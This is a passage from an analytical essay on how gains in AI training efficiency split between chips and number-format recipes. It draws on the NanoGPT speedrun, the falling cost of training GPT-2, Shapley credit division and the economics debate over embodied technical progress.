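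Besides making a central estimate, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges he considers plausible, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of such an acceleration. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

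Removing the whole format gain from his estimate would also be wrong. His model holds the stock of chips fixed, so a switch to 8 bits that works on existing chips lets them run more AI researchers and belongs in the rate. But the rate should exclude any saving that requires buying Blackwell chips.

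## The falling cost of training GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the largest version of its language model GPT-2. Other developers have since trained models of the same quality on known hardware and published how long it took, and by January 2026 the cost had fallen to $73. The target quality stays the same throughout, so an analyst can compare the chips, operations and running time at each date without inferring them from what companies charge.

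### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model has to reach a cross-entropy loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Andrej Karpathy set the baseline of 45 minutes in May 2024 with llm.c, his program for reproducing the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page from February 2025, gives the rules and the early records. Contestants may change the model, the optimizer and the number formats, but not the stream of training text. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show with 99% confidence that their average loss meets the target.

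The record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) gives a time of 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year, and Wang (2026) reports 77 seconds in June 2026, a 35-fold speedup over Karpathy's starting time.

Most of the records come from changes to the model or the optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight updates. The table lists four that came mainly from making existing operations run faster. Muon is an optimizer, and PyTorch is the software library the code runs on.

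| Date | Change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dividing Muon's work among the chips | 15.2 | 13.1 | 1.16× |
| October 2024 | Newer version of PyTorch | 13.1 | 12.0 | 1.09× |
| November 2024 | Activations in BF16 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 1.05× |
| January 2025 | Output head in FP8, with two other changes | 3.4 | 3.14 | 1.08× |

The last record is the only one on the list up to February 2025 that introduced FP8 arithmetic. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) classifies it as "Data Type", but the same submission shifted the model's output values and changed how the learning rate falls at the end of training. The FP8 head alone may therefore have saved less than 8%.

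The output head takes up a much larger share of the arithmetic in a model as small as GPT-2 than in DeepSeek-V3, so it's a natural place to start lowering precision. DeepSeek, by contrast, kept the output head of DeepSeek-V3 in higher precision.

### Operations and running time

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used the speedrun to test whether studies that count FLOP miss much of the fall in training cost. Gundlach asked two AI coding assistants, Claude and Codex, to estimate the training tokens and FLOP used for each record. The estimated FLOP fell almost as fast as the running time. Together, changes that saved time without reducing FLOP sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1 from 2024 to 2026.

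The contest's own figures support the same conclusion. By January 2025, running time had fallen 15-fold, while the number of training tokens had fallen 13.7-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. If each token took the same number of operations throughout, that leaves a factor of 1.1 for everything else.

This is a net figure, however, so low precision may have contributed more than it suggests. The four speedups in the table multiply to 1.44×. If the net gain was only 1.1×, other records must have reduced operations by a larger factor than they reduced time. For example, limiting attention to a shorter stretch of text takes fewer operations, but the remaining ones may use the tensor cores less fully. The estimate is also sensitive to error, because a 10% error in the FLOP of the first or last record would be as large as the gain. On a second track, for a model with about 350 million parameters,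 Gundlach found a wider gap between FLOP and running time.

He also cautions that llm.c was already well optimized in 2024. It used FlashAttention and combined many small steps into single programs for the chip, so contestants had less left to gain from such optimizations. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that optimizing for a fixed set of hardware might yield 20× over a hasty first version, but only about 3× over one that engineers had already worked on for months.

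### Why the speedrun credits FP8 to the recipe

Every contestant uses the same chips, so the hardware factor in the speedrun is always 1. The H100 already had FP8 units when Karpathy set the initial time, but they made no difference until a contestant wrote a recipe that used them. The whole gain then counted as a software improvement.

In such a contest, the 8-bit recipe from the invented example at the start would get credit for 1.5× on the new chip and 1× on the old one. Use of FP8 also depends on the chip in nanochat, Karpathy's later project for training small models. A version of its documentation hosted by Mintlify includes an instruction to leave the FP8 option off on chips that don't support it.

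A speedrun result is therefore safe to multiply by a fixed-format hardware series. From the A100 to the H100, peak speed in 16 bits rises by a factor of 3.2. If utilization stays the same and the FP8 head adds a factor of 1.08, the combined gain is about 3.4×. A best-format series compares the A100 in 16 bits with the H100 in 8 bits, a factor of 6.3, and multiplying that by 1.08 gives 6.9×. The second figure counts the FP8 head twice, but most of its error comes from applying the 8-bit peak to the whole run when only the head runs in FP8.

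### GPT-2 XL from 2019 to 2024

The speedrun doesn't cover gains before 2024, so Gundlach estimated those from GPT-2 XL, the version with 1.5 billion parameters. He puts the cost of training it in 2019 at $43,000 to $50,000 and uses the higher figure. In 2024, Karpathy reproduced the model in 24 hours on eight H100s. At $28 an hour for all eight, this cost $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

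OpenAI had used Google's TPU v3, which performed 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour. Gundlach compares this with an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second for $3.44 an hour, which gives 11 times as many operations per dollar. He estimates that Karpathy also needed about a third as many operations, because he had better text and didn't train on it repeatedly. These two gains leave a remainder:

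**$50,000 ÷ 11 ÷ 3 = $1,515, and $1,515 ÷ $672 = 2.25**

Gundlach attributes the 2.25× to better utilization and other gains that don't reduce FLOP. (He rounds the 11 to 10 in the main text, which would give 2.5×.)

The figure of 1,979 is too high for this purpose. An H100 reaches that speed only in 8 bits, or in 16 bits with sparsity. Its 16-bit peak without sparsity is 989.5. The 2024 run very probably used 16-bit arithmetic, since the speedrun's code descends from llm.c and its contestants added FP8 only in January 2025. Nanochat didn't get an FP8 option until 2026. The table repeats the calculation with the 989.5 peak.

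| | With 1,979 trillion operations/s | With 989.5 trillion operations/s |
|---|---|---|
| More operations per dollar | 11× | 5.5× |
| Fewer operations | 3× | 3× |
| Remainder | 2.25× | 4.5× |
| Total fall in cost | 74× | 74× |

The total is the same with either peak, but gains that don't reduce FLOP look smaller than the saving in operations with the higher peak and larger with the 16-bit peak. Using the 16-bit peak therefore weakens Gundlach's conclusion that such gains are relatively minor, at least for the years before the speedrun.

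Better utilization can account for most of the 4.5×. OpenAI's 32 TPU devices could have performed 8.1 × 10²¹ operations in 168 hours at their peak. GPT-2's 40 GB of training text is about 10.7 billion tokens, and Gundlach assumes that OpenAI trained on it 10 times. That takes 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, or 12% of the peak. Karpathy's run on about 30 billion tokens took 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 39% of the H100s' 16-bit peak. Utilization therefore rose by a factor of 3.3. Most of the remaining difference comes from using $50,000 instead of $43,000 and from rounding the saving in operations down to 3×.

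OpenAI never published the number of passes through the training text. In its database, which Gundlach quotes, Epoch AI calls 12 the most credible figure but puts the average of the plausible values at about 20. Gundlach rejects 20 because it makes the remainder less than 1, which would mean that software had become worse. But with 20 passes and a 2019 cost of $43,000, the remainder is 0.97× only if we use the 8-bit peak of 1,979, and it rises to 1.9× if we use 989.5. So 20 passes is still a reasonable assumption, and the remainder could be anywhere from about 2× to 4.5×. Gundlach warns that errors in the prices and the number of passes could change his result by a factor of four.

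OpenAI probably also trained in 16 bits, because the TPU v3's matrix units multiply BF16 numbers. If so, low precision contributes nothing to either corrected factor. The 11× includes a doubling in hardware speed from 8-bit arithmetic, which the 2024 run didn't use. An analyst could keep the 11× by measuring Karpathy's utilization against the 8-bit peak, which would make it about 20%. The 2.25× would then be the rise in utilization after accounting for the unused 8-bit speed.

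### The 600-fold fall to nanochat

Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026) reports a further drop in cost, to $73. On 29 January 2026, he trained a nanochat model in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, which together cost $24 an hour. The model scored 0.2585 on CORE, an average over 22 tests, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2. Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data for the 600-fold saving but doesn't divide it among them.

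Byrnes offers a rough division:

**600 = 6 (hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimizations) × 8 (data)**

The 6 comes from compounding Epoch AI's 30% a year over seven years. The learning algorithm includes the design of the model and the optimizer. Optimizations are gains specific to a hardware setup, such as FlashAttention and better parallelization. Byrnes considers the large factor for data plausible because nanochat trained on text selected for educational value, and CORE tests knowledge and reasoning. He presents the numbers as a plausibility check and did not measure them.

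Published figures allow a partial test. Mintlify reports a total of 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the run, which took 10,949 seconds. That is 494 trillion operations a second on each chip, or 50% of its 16-bit peak. The table compares this run with the 2019 run under two assumptions about how many times OpenAI went through the training text. Better algorithms and better data both reduce the number of operations, so the test can't separate their effects.

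| | Byrnes | 10 passes in 2019 | 20 passes in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More operations per dollar (hardware) | 6× | 6.3× | 6.3× |
| Fewer operations (learning algorithm and data) | 40× | 22× | 44× |
| Higher utilization (optimizations) | 2.5× | 4.2× | 2.1× |
| Total | 600× | 590× | 590× |

Byrnes took his hardware factor from a general trend, but it nearly matches the gain calculated directly from the two chips' 16-bit speeds and rental prices. His other factors are close to those in the column for 20 passes. If OpenAI made only 10 passes, his factor for operations would be too high and his factor for utilization too low.

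None of Karpathy's four factors includes a gain from a shorter number format, because the $73 run used BF16. He added FP8 four days later and cut the training time from 3.04 to 2.91 hours (a 1.04× speedup), saving about $3. He also made the model slightly larger and trained it on less text per parameter, so the gain isn't due to FP8 alone.

Byrnes's categories don't settle whether the FP8 gain belongs under hardware or optimizations. He puts details of quantization under optimizations, but counts a new chip's faster low-precision arithmetic as hardware. His hardware factor of 6× matches the 16-bit speeds, so the FP8 gain has to go under optimizations. If he had used the H100's 8-bit peak, the hardware factor would have been about 12.6×, and the optimizations factor would have to be about half as large to keep the same total.

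GPT-2 probably used 16-bit arithmetic from the start, so this cost history may leave out the largest gain from low precision, the move from FP32 to 16 bits on tensor cores. A history that began with a language model trained in FP32 would show a larger fall in cost, and that gain would have to be attributed to algorithms, hardware or both.

### From GPT-2 to frontier models

Nanochat's 4% saving from FP8 is a poor guide to how much FP8 saves in larger runs. *μnit Scaling* (2025) found that FP8 processed text 25–33% faster than BF16 on models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Its method fixes scaling factors in advance, so they do not have to be calculated during training. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports a 7–22% cut in training time, with the largest savings on long inputs.

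These results measure speed, while nanochat's result also includes any drop in quality, because the model still has to reach GPT-2's score. *Puro-2B* (2026) measured that drop separately. At equal compute, FP8 raised the validation loss by 0.003 to 0.004 on models with 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters. Closing this small gap takes some extra training, which reduces the time saved.

Other speedrun gains carry over to larger models only in part. In October 2024, contestants scaled their code up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for $233. Ecosyste.ms lists $576 for Karpathy's version, about 2.5 times as much. By then, training the small model had become at least 3.4 times as fast. The two comparisons use different measures of quality, but Gundlach also finds slightly larger gains at small scale. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, says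 some of its methods are unlikely to work on much larger models. Karpathy found that settings tuned on small models didn't always suit bigger ones.

At least one method has spread beyond the contest. *Aster* (2026), a paper on an AI system for scientific research, reports that Muon became well known through the speedrun and that Moonshot AI used it to train Kimi K2. The AI system also set a speedrun record, cutting the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds with faster code for the chip. As runs become this short, fixed overheads such as loading data take up a larger share of the time, so the contest becomes less like a training run that lasts for weeks.

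DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 85,000 times as many operations as the $73 nanochat run. GPT-2 comparisons therefore miss algorithmic gains that grow with scale, such as the Transformer's advantage over older networks. They also miss gains that make large runs possible. Gundlach suggests that developers value FlashAttention and better parallelization partly because these let them train models that would otherwise be impractical. FP8's memory savings similarly helped DeepSeek, but a model the size of GPT-2 fits easily on a single H100 in 16 bits.

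## Rules for dividing a joint gain

An analyst who picks a hardware factor, as Byrnes did for the falling cost of GPT-2, also decides how to divide a joint gain, usually without stating a rule.

The table applies four possible rules to the invented example. The 8-bit recipe alone leaves training speed per dollar at 1, the new chip alone raises it to 2, and the two together raise it to 3.

| Rule | Chip | Recipe | Interaction term | Product |
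|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the chip first | 2 | 1.5 | – | 3 |
| Credit the recipe first | 3 | 1 | – | 3 |
| Shapley average in logarithms | 2.45 | 1.22 | – | 3 |
| Report the interaction separately | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

### Crediting one change at a time

The top two rules start from the old chip and the 16-bit recipe, change one thing at a time, and credit each change with the gain at that step. The interaction term of 1.5 goes to whichever change comes second.

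When two improvements are substitutes, the one counted first gets all the credit. In the earlier example of loss scaling and BF16 hardware, either one alone gives a 3× speedup, and adding the other gives no further speedup. An analyst who counts loss scaling first credits it with 3× and BF16 with 1×, and counting BF16 first reverses the credit.

Using a different order for each factor produces the errors in the opening example. Treating the chip and the recipe as if each came second gives 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and treating them as if each came first gives 2 × 1 = 2.

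Economists call a similar problem path dependence. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, a history of productivity measurement, explains that an index may not return to its starting value when an economy leaves a point by one route and comes back by another. Suppose a developer buys the new chip, adopts the 8-bit recipe, returns to the old chip and then returns to the 16-bit recipe. Speed rises from 1 to 2 and then 3, falls to 1, and stays there. If an analyst credits each change in speed to the component that was switched, the hardware index is multiplied by 2 and later divided by 3, and the algorithm index is multiplied by 1.5. The developer is back at the start, but hardware appears to be a third worse and algorithms 50% better.

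### The Shapley average

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. It averages each contributor's gain over every possible order of arrival. Logarithms turn multiplied gains into sums, so the calculation for the example is

**chip: ½ × (ln 2 + ln 3) = 0.896, a factor of 2.45**

**recipe: ½ × (ln 1.5 + ln 1) = 0.203, a factor of 1.22**

The two logarithms add to ln 3, so the factors multiply to 3. With two contributors, the rule gives each the gain it delivers alone, multiplied by the square root of the interaction term (√1.5 ≈ 1.22).

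The Shapley rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole gain.
- Contributors that add the same amount in every combination get equal shares.
- A contributor that never adds anything gets nothing.
- If an analyst adds two gains together, each contributor's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

These conditions ignore who had the idea, how much each side spent and whether someone else would soon have supplied the missing part.

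The chip's share also depends on the scale used to measure the gain. On a logarithmic scale, the chip gets 82% of the gain. In units of speed, the total gain is 2 and the chip gets 1.5 of it, or 75%. In dollars, the cost of the run falls from $12 million to $4 million, and the chip gets $7 million of the $8 million saving, or 88%.

The split also depends on how many contributors the analyst counts. Suppose the 8-bit recipe consists of fine-grained scaling and more precise sums, and 8-bit training fails if either is missing. An analyst who counts these as two contributors divides the interaction term three ways. Although the chip and the recipe are unchanged, the chip's factor falls from 2.45 to 2.29, and the two parts of the recipe together get 1.31.

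Sun and colleagues' measurements of ResNet-50 allow the same calculation with real data. The Volta chip contributes 1.75× if it comes first and 2.78× if it comes second, while mixed precision contributes 1.30× or 2.06×. The Shapley factors are 2.21 for the chip and 1.64 for mixed precision. Mixed precision gets more credit here than in the invented example, mainly because it also speeds up training on the older Pascal chip.

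An analyst who reports the interaction separately doesn't have to divide it, and readers can see how much of the gain needs both the chip and the recipe. But a forecast with one growth rate for hardware and one for algorithms doesn't include an interaction term. The number of possible interaction terms also grows quickly, from 1 with two contributors to 1,013 with ten.

### Technical progress embodied in machines

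Economists faced the same problem with machinery in general. In 1957, Robert Solow proposed measuring technical progress as the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Anything left out of the measured inputs is therefore counted as technical progress, just as an omitted format gain is counted in the algorithmic factor of *The Price of Progress*.

Hercowitz's *The "Embodiment" Controversy* describes a 1960s dispute between Solow and Dale Jorgenson over two kinds of progress. Disembodied progress raises output without new investment, as a better way of organising a factory might, while embodied progress takes effect only when firms invest in new equipment.

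Solow's 1957 method treats all progress as disembodied. His 1960 paper, "Investment and Technical Progress", criticised the assumption that "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical progress" (quoted in Greenwood and Jovanovic, *Accounting for Growth*, 2001). Its model assumed instead that all progress comes in new equipment. *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"* (Solow, 2001) gives the example of the jet engine, which could not raise productivity until airlines bought jets.

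The 8-bit recipe fits neither model. It needs a new chip, so it isn't disembodied, but a developer who buys the chip doesn't automatically get the recipe. Other low-precision methods are closer to what Solow calls retrofitting, in which firms add new technology to old equipment at little expense. A provider that rounds a model's weights to 4 bits, for example, can serve small batches faster on chips it already owns.

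### Why prices and quantities may not be enough

Solow compares two ways in which an economy could progress. In one, the same machine takes less labour to make each year. In the other, making a machine always takes the same labour, but newer machines are more productive. Total output and price indexes look the same in both cases. Similarly, halving a chip's price and doubling its speed at the same price both halve the cost of computing.

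Better machines can also be hard to tell apart from better methods. Jorgenson recalls in *Technology in Growth Theory* that his 1966 paper "The Embodiment Hypothesis" showed that the same economic growth could be attributed to either. Part of the reason, Hulten explains, is that machines are both a product of the economy and an input to it. Statisticians who overlook an improvement in new machines therefore understate output, which makes productivity growth look too low, and understate capital, which makes it look too high. These errors cancel exactly on one particular path of steady growth.

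Hulten also describes a problem, identified by Robert Hall in 1968, that remains even when economists have data on machines of every age. Suppose a new chip completed 100 tasks a day in 2024. In 2025, a new chip completes 130 and the 2024 chip still completes 100. The 2025 chip may be 30% better, with methods unchanged. Or better methods may have made every chip 30% more productive, while the 2024 chip lost 23% of its capacity through wear. Both explanations fit all three numbers, and if progress continues at a constant rate, more years of the same data won't distinguish between them.

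An engineer can settle the question for AI chips by rerunning the 2024 program on the 2024 chip to check for wear, then running the new program on the same chip. Testing both programs on both chips fills in the two-by-two table, as Sun and colleagues did for ResNet-50. An outsider can't do this test with token prices alone, because they reflect only the combined effect of a provider's chips, methods and profit margins.

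### What quality-adjusted prices add

A quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed amount of capability, whatever machine provides it. Statisticians often estimate it with hedonic regressions, which calculate how much buyers pay for each feature of a product, such as a computer's processor speed or memory. According to Hulten, a 1986 study of this kind found that official price statistics had largely missed the computer revolution. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis then began adjusting computer prices for quality. Jorgenson says his 1967 paper with Zvi Griliches used quality-adjusted prices to resolve the ambiguity he had found a year earlier.

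Greenwood and Jovanovic show how these prices can measure embodied progress. In their version of Solow's 1960 model,

**yearly change in capital = investment × q − depreciation**

where *q* is the amount of quality-adjusted equipment that a unit of spending buys. In a competitive market, *q* is 1 divided by the price of new equipment relative to consumer goods. That price fell by about 4% a year after the Second World War, so they estimate that equipment improved by about 4% a year. In estimates of effective compute, FLOP per dollar plays the same role as *q*.

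Estimates of how much productivity growth comes from embodied progress vary widely. Hulten's *Growth Accounting When Technical Change is Embodied in Capital* (1992) puts the share at up to 20% for US manufacturing from 1949 to 1983. Hulten later cited an estimate about twice as high for the whole US economy over the same years, and another of 58% for 1954 to 1990.

Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, whose study produced the 58% figure, adjusted investment for inflation using the price of consumer goods instead of the price of investment goods, so part of the difference comes from an accounting choice. They argued that Jorgenson's method severely understates embodied progress. *Investment specific technological change and growth accounting*, a Bank of England paper, argues in response that their model of technology is a special case of Jorgenson's, and that economists can translate statements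 about one measure into the other.

For chips, an analyst still has to decide whether fast 8-bit arithmetic counts as quality. If the new chip in the invented example costs as much as the old one, the price of training speed falls by half in 16-bit arithmetic. It falls by two thirds in the best available format, but only for developers who have the 8-bit recipe.

A hedonic regression would estimate the value of 8-bit units from what buyers pay for them, which would probably be little before a recipe for using them existed and more afterwards. The recipe would therefore raise the chip's measured quality. Solow doubts that whoever profits from better equipment is necessarily the source of the improvement, so a chip maker's profits from low-precision units are weak evidence that the whole gain belongs to hardware.

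### Accounting and causation

A rule for dividing a gain doesn't establish what caused it. The two-by-two table compares chips and recipes that already exist, but it can't show whether anyone would have developed the recipe without the chip, or built the chip without expecting a recipe.

Hulten found that, by standard accounting, productivity growth contributed 34% of the growth in US output from 1948 to 1966. But technical progress also makes investment more profitable, so firms install more capital. When Hulten included this extra capital, the contribution rose to 64%. An 8-bit recipe could similarly make it worthwhile to buy more chips, and a standard breakdown would attribute the extra computing to spending.

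Researchers try shorter number formats and chip makers then adapt to them, a cycle that Epoch AI regards as a form of co-design. Chip makers also develop innovations that AI labs later adopt. Epoch AI cites papers from 2014 and 2015, before the V100 introduced tensor cores, as early evidence that low precision is good enough for machine learning. An analyst who dates the recipe from those papers would conclude that it came before the chip, while one who dates it from *Mixed Precision Training* would conclude that both arrived in the same year.

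*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper about research in the era of large language models, recommends developing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available. This can create a market that encourages chip makers to build it. If this strategy works, crediting the chip first gives hardware part of a gain that researchers helped cause.

Hardware also affects which ideas succeed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but the networks became widely accepted only after graphics chips made them practical to train. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to classify images of cats. A year later, another team did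 the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

The lottery also affects compression methods. In 2020, Hooker named two successful ones that existing chips didn't support: weight-specific quantization and unstructured pruning, which removes weights in any pattern. She expected later chips to support them. The A100 partly supports pruning, since it can skip two of every four weights. Hooker explains that chip makers prefer established methods because a new chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to produce, and is viable only if it stays in use for more than three years.

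A format that brings no speedup on existing chips, such as DeepSeek's LogFMT, may therefore still be good. Such ideas rarely appear in estimates of progress because developers don't use them. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that co-design can lock in whatever is convenient. For example, chips optimised for Transformers could hold back text diffusion, another kind of language model that might prove better in the long run.

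### Choosing a rule for a purpose

To forecast spending, an analyst needs the joint gain and the share of developers who will use the recipe. All four rules give the right total for a developer who has both the chip and the recipe. Crediting the chip first leaves 1.5× for the recipe and is convenient because it matches a hardware series that holds the number format fixed. A separate interaction term helps when only some developers adopt the recipe. If all developers buy the new chip but only half train in 8 bits, the average run costs $5 million instead of $12 million, a gain of 2.4×.

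Forecasts that hold the stock of chips fixed, such as Tadepalli's model of AI research, need the recipe's gain on chips already installed. In the example, that gain is 1× on old chips and 1.5× on new ones. If a company had spent equal amounts on each type, its total speed would rise from 3 to 4, a gain of 1.33×. The Shapley figure of 1.22× would match a company's gain only by coincidence.

Export controls can deny a developer the chip but not the recipes that other companies have already published. The relevant figure is what the chip adds for a developer who already has the recipe, so the analyst should credit the recipe first. Losing access to the new chip cuts that developer's speed per dollar by a factor of 3, compared with 2 for a developer who trains in 16 bits. In serving, the loss ranges from nothing to the whole gain, depending on the batch size.

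A manager deciding whether to fund work on the 8-bit recipe needs to know only that it would save $2 million per run on the company's new chips. Dividing credit after the work is done is harder. The company would lose $2 million of its $8 million saving without the recipe and all of it without the chip, so rewarding each side for the loss it could cause would take $10 million, more than the whole saving. The Shapley division gives $7 million to the chip and $1 million to the recipe, which adds up to the total. But it is only a convention for sharing credit, and it doesn't show how much further research would achieve.

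### The nine cases compared

In the engineering cases, release dates show the order of events, and tests on different chips show how much of the gain remains on old hardware. The measurement cases often lack this information, so the table gives the order assumed or recorded in each measure.

| Case | Which came first | Does the gain survive on old chips? | Where published accounts put it |
|---|---|---|---|
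| 16-bit training | Chip and recipe both in 2017 | Partly: 1.3× on Pascal, 2.1× on Volta | Hardware (Dally); algorithms (Sanderson and colleagues) |
| 8-bit training in DeepSeek-V3 | Chip in 2022, recipe in 2024 | Only savings in memory and traffic | Hardware (Dally, for FP8 in general); algorithms (Josephson) |
| 4-bit training | Chip in 2024, recipe in 2025 | No faster arithmetic | Hardware (Dally, for the 4-bit peak) |
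| Quantized serving | Recipe for 4-bit weights; chip for INT8 arithmetic | Mostly in small batches, little in large ones | Hardware (Dally); algorithms (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues) |
| Hardware price-performance trends | Chip, because the series records its speed at release | Not measured | Hardware in a best-format series; left out of a fixed-format series |
| Export controls and compute thresholds | Chip, because exporters classify it before use | Not measured | Mostly left out of TPP; extra computation under training thresholds |
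| Effective-compute estimates | Not recorded | Not measured | Physical compute if measured in FLOP; algorithms if measured in chip-hours or dollars on the same chips |
| Token prices | Unknown, because providers rarely publish their formats | Partly, through smaller weights and caches | Algorithms (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues); technology residual (Du) |
| Cost of training GPT-2 | Chip, because the H100 had FP8 units before contestants used them | No FP8 speedup without FP8 units | Software in the speedrun; optimizations in Byrnes's breakdown |
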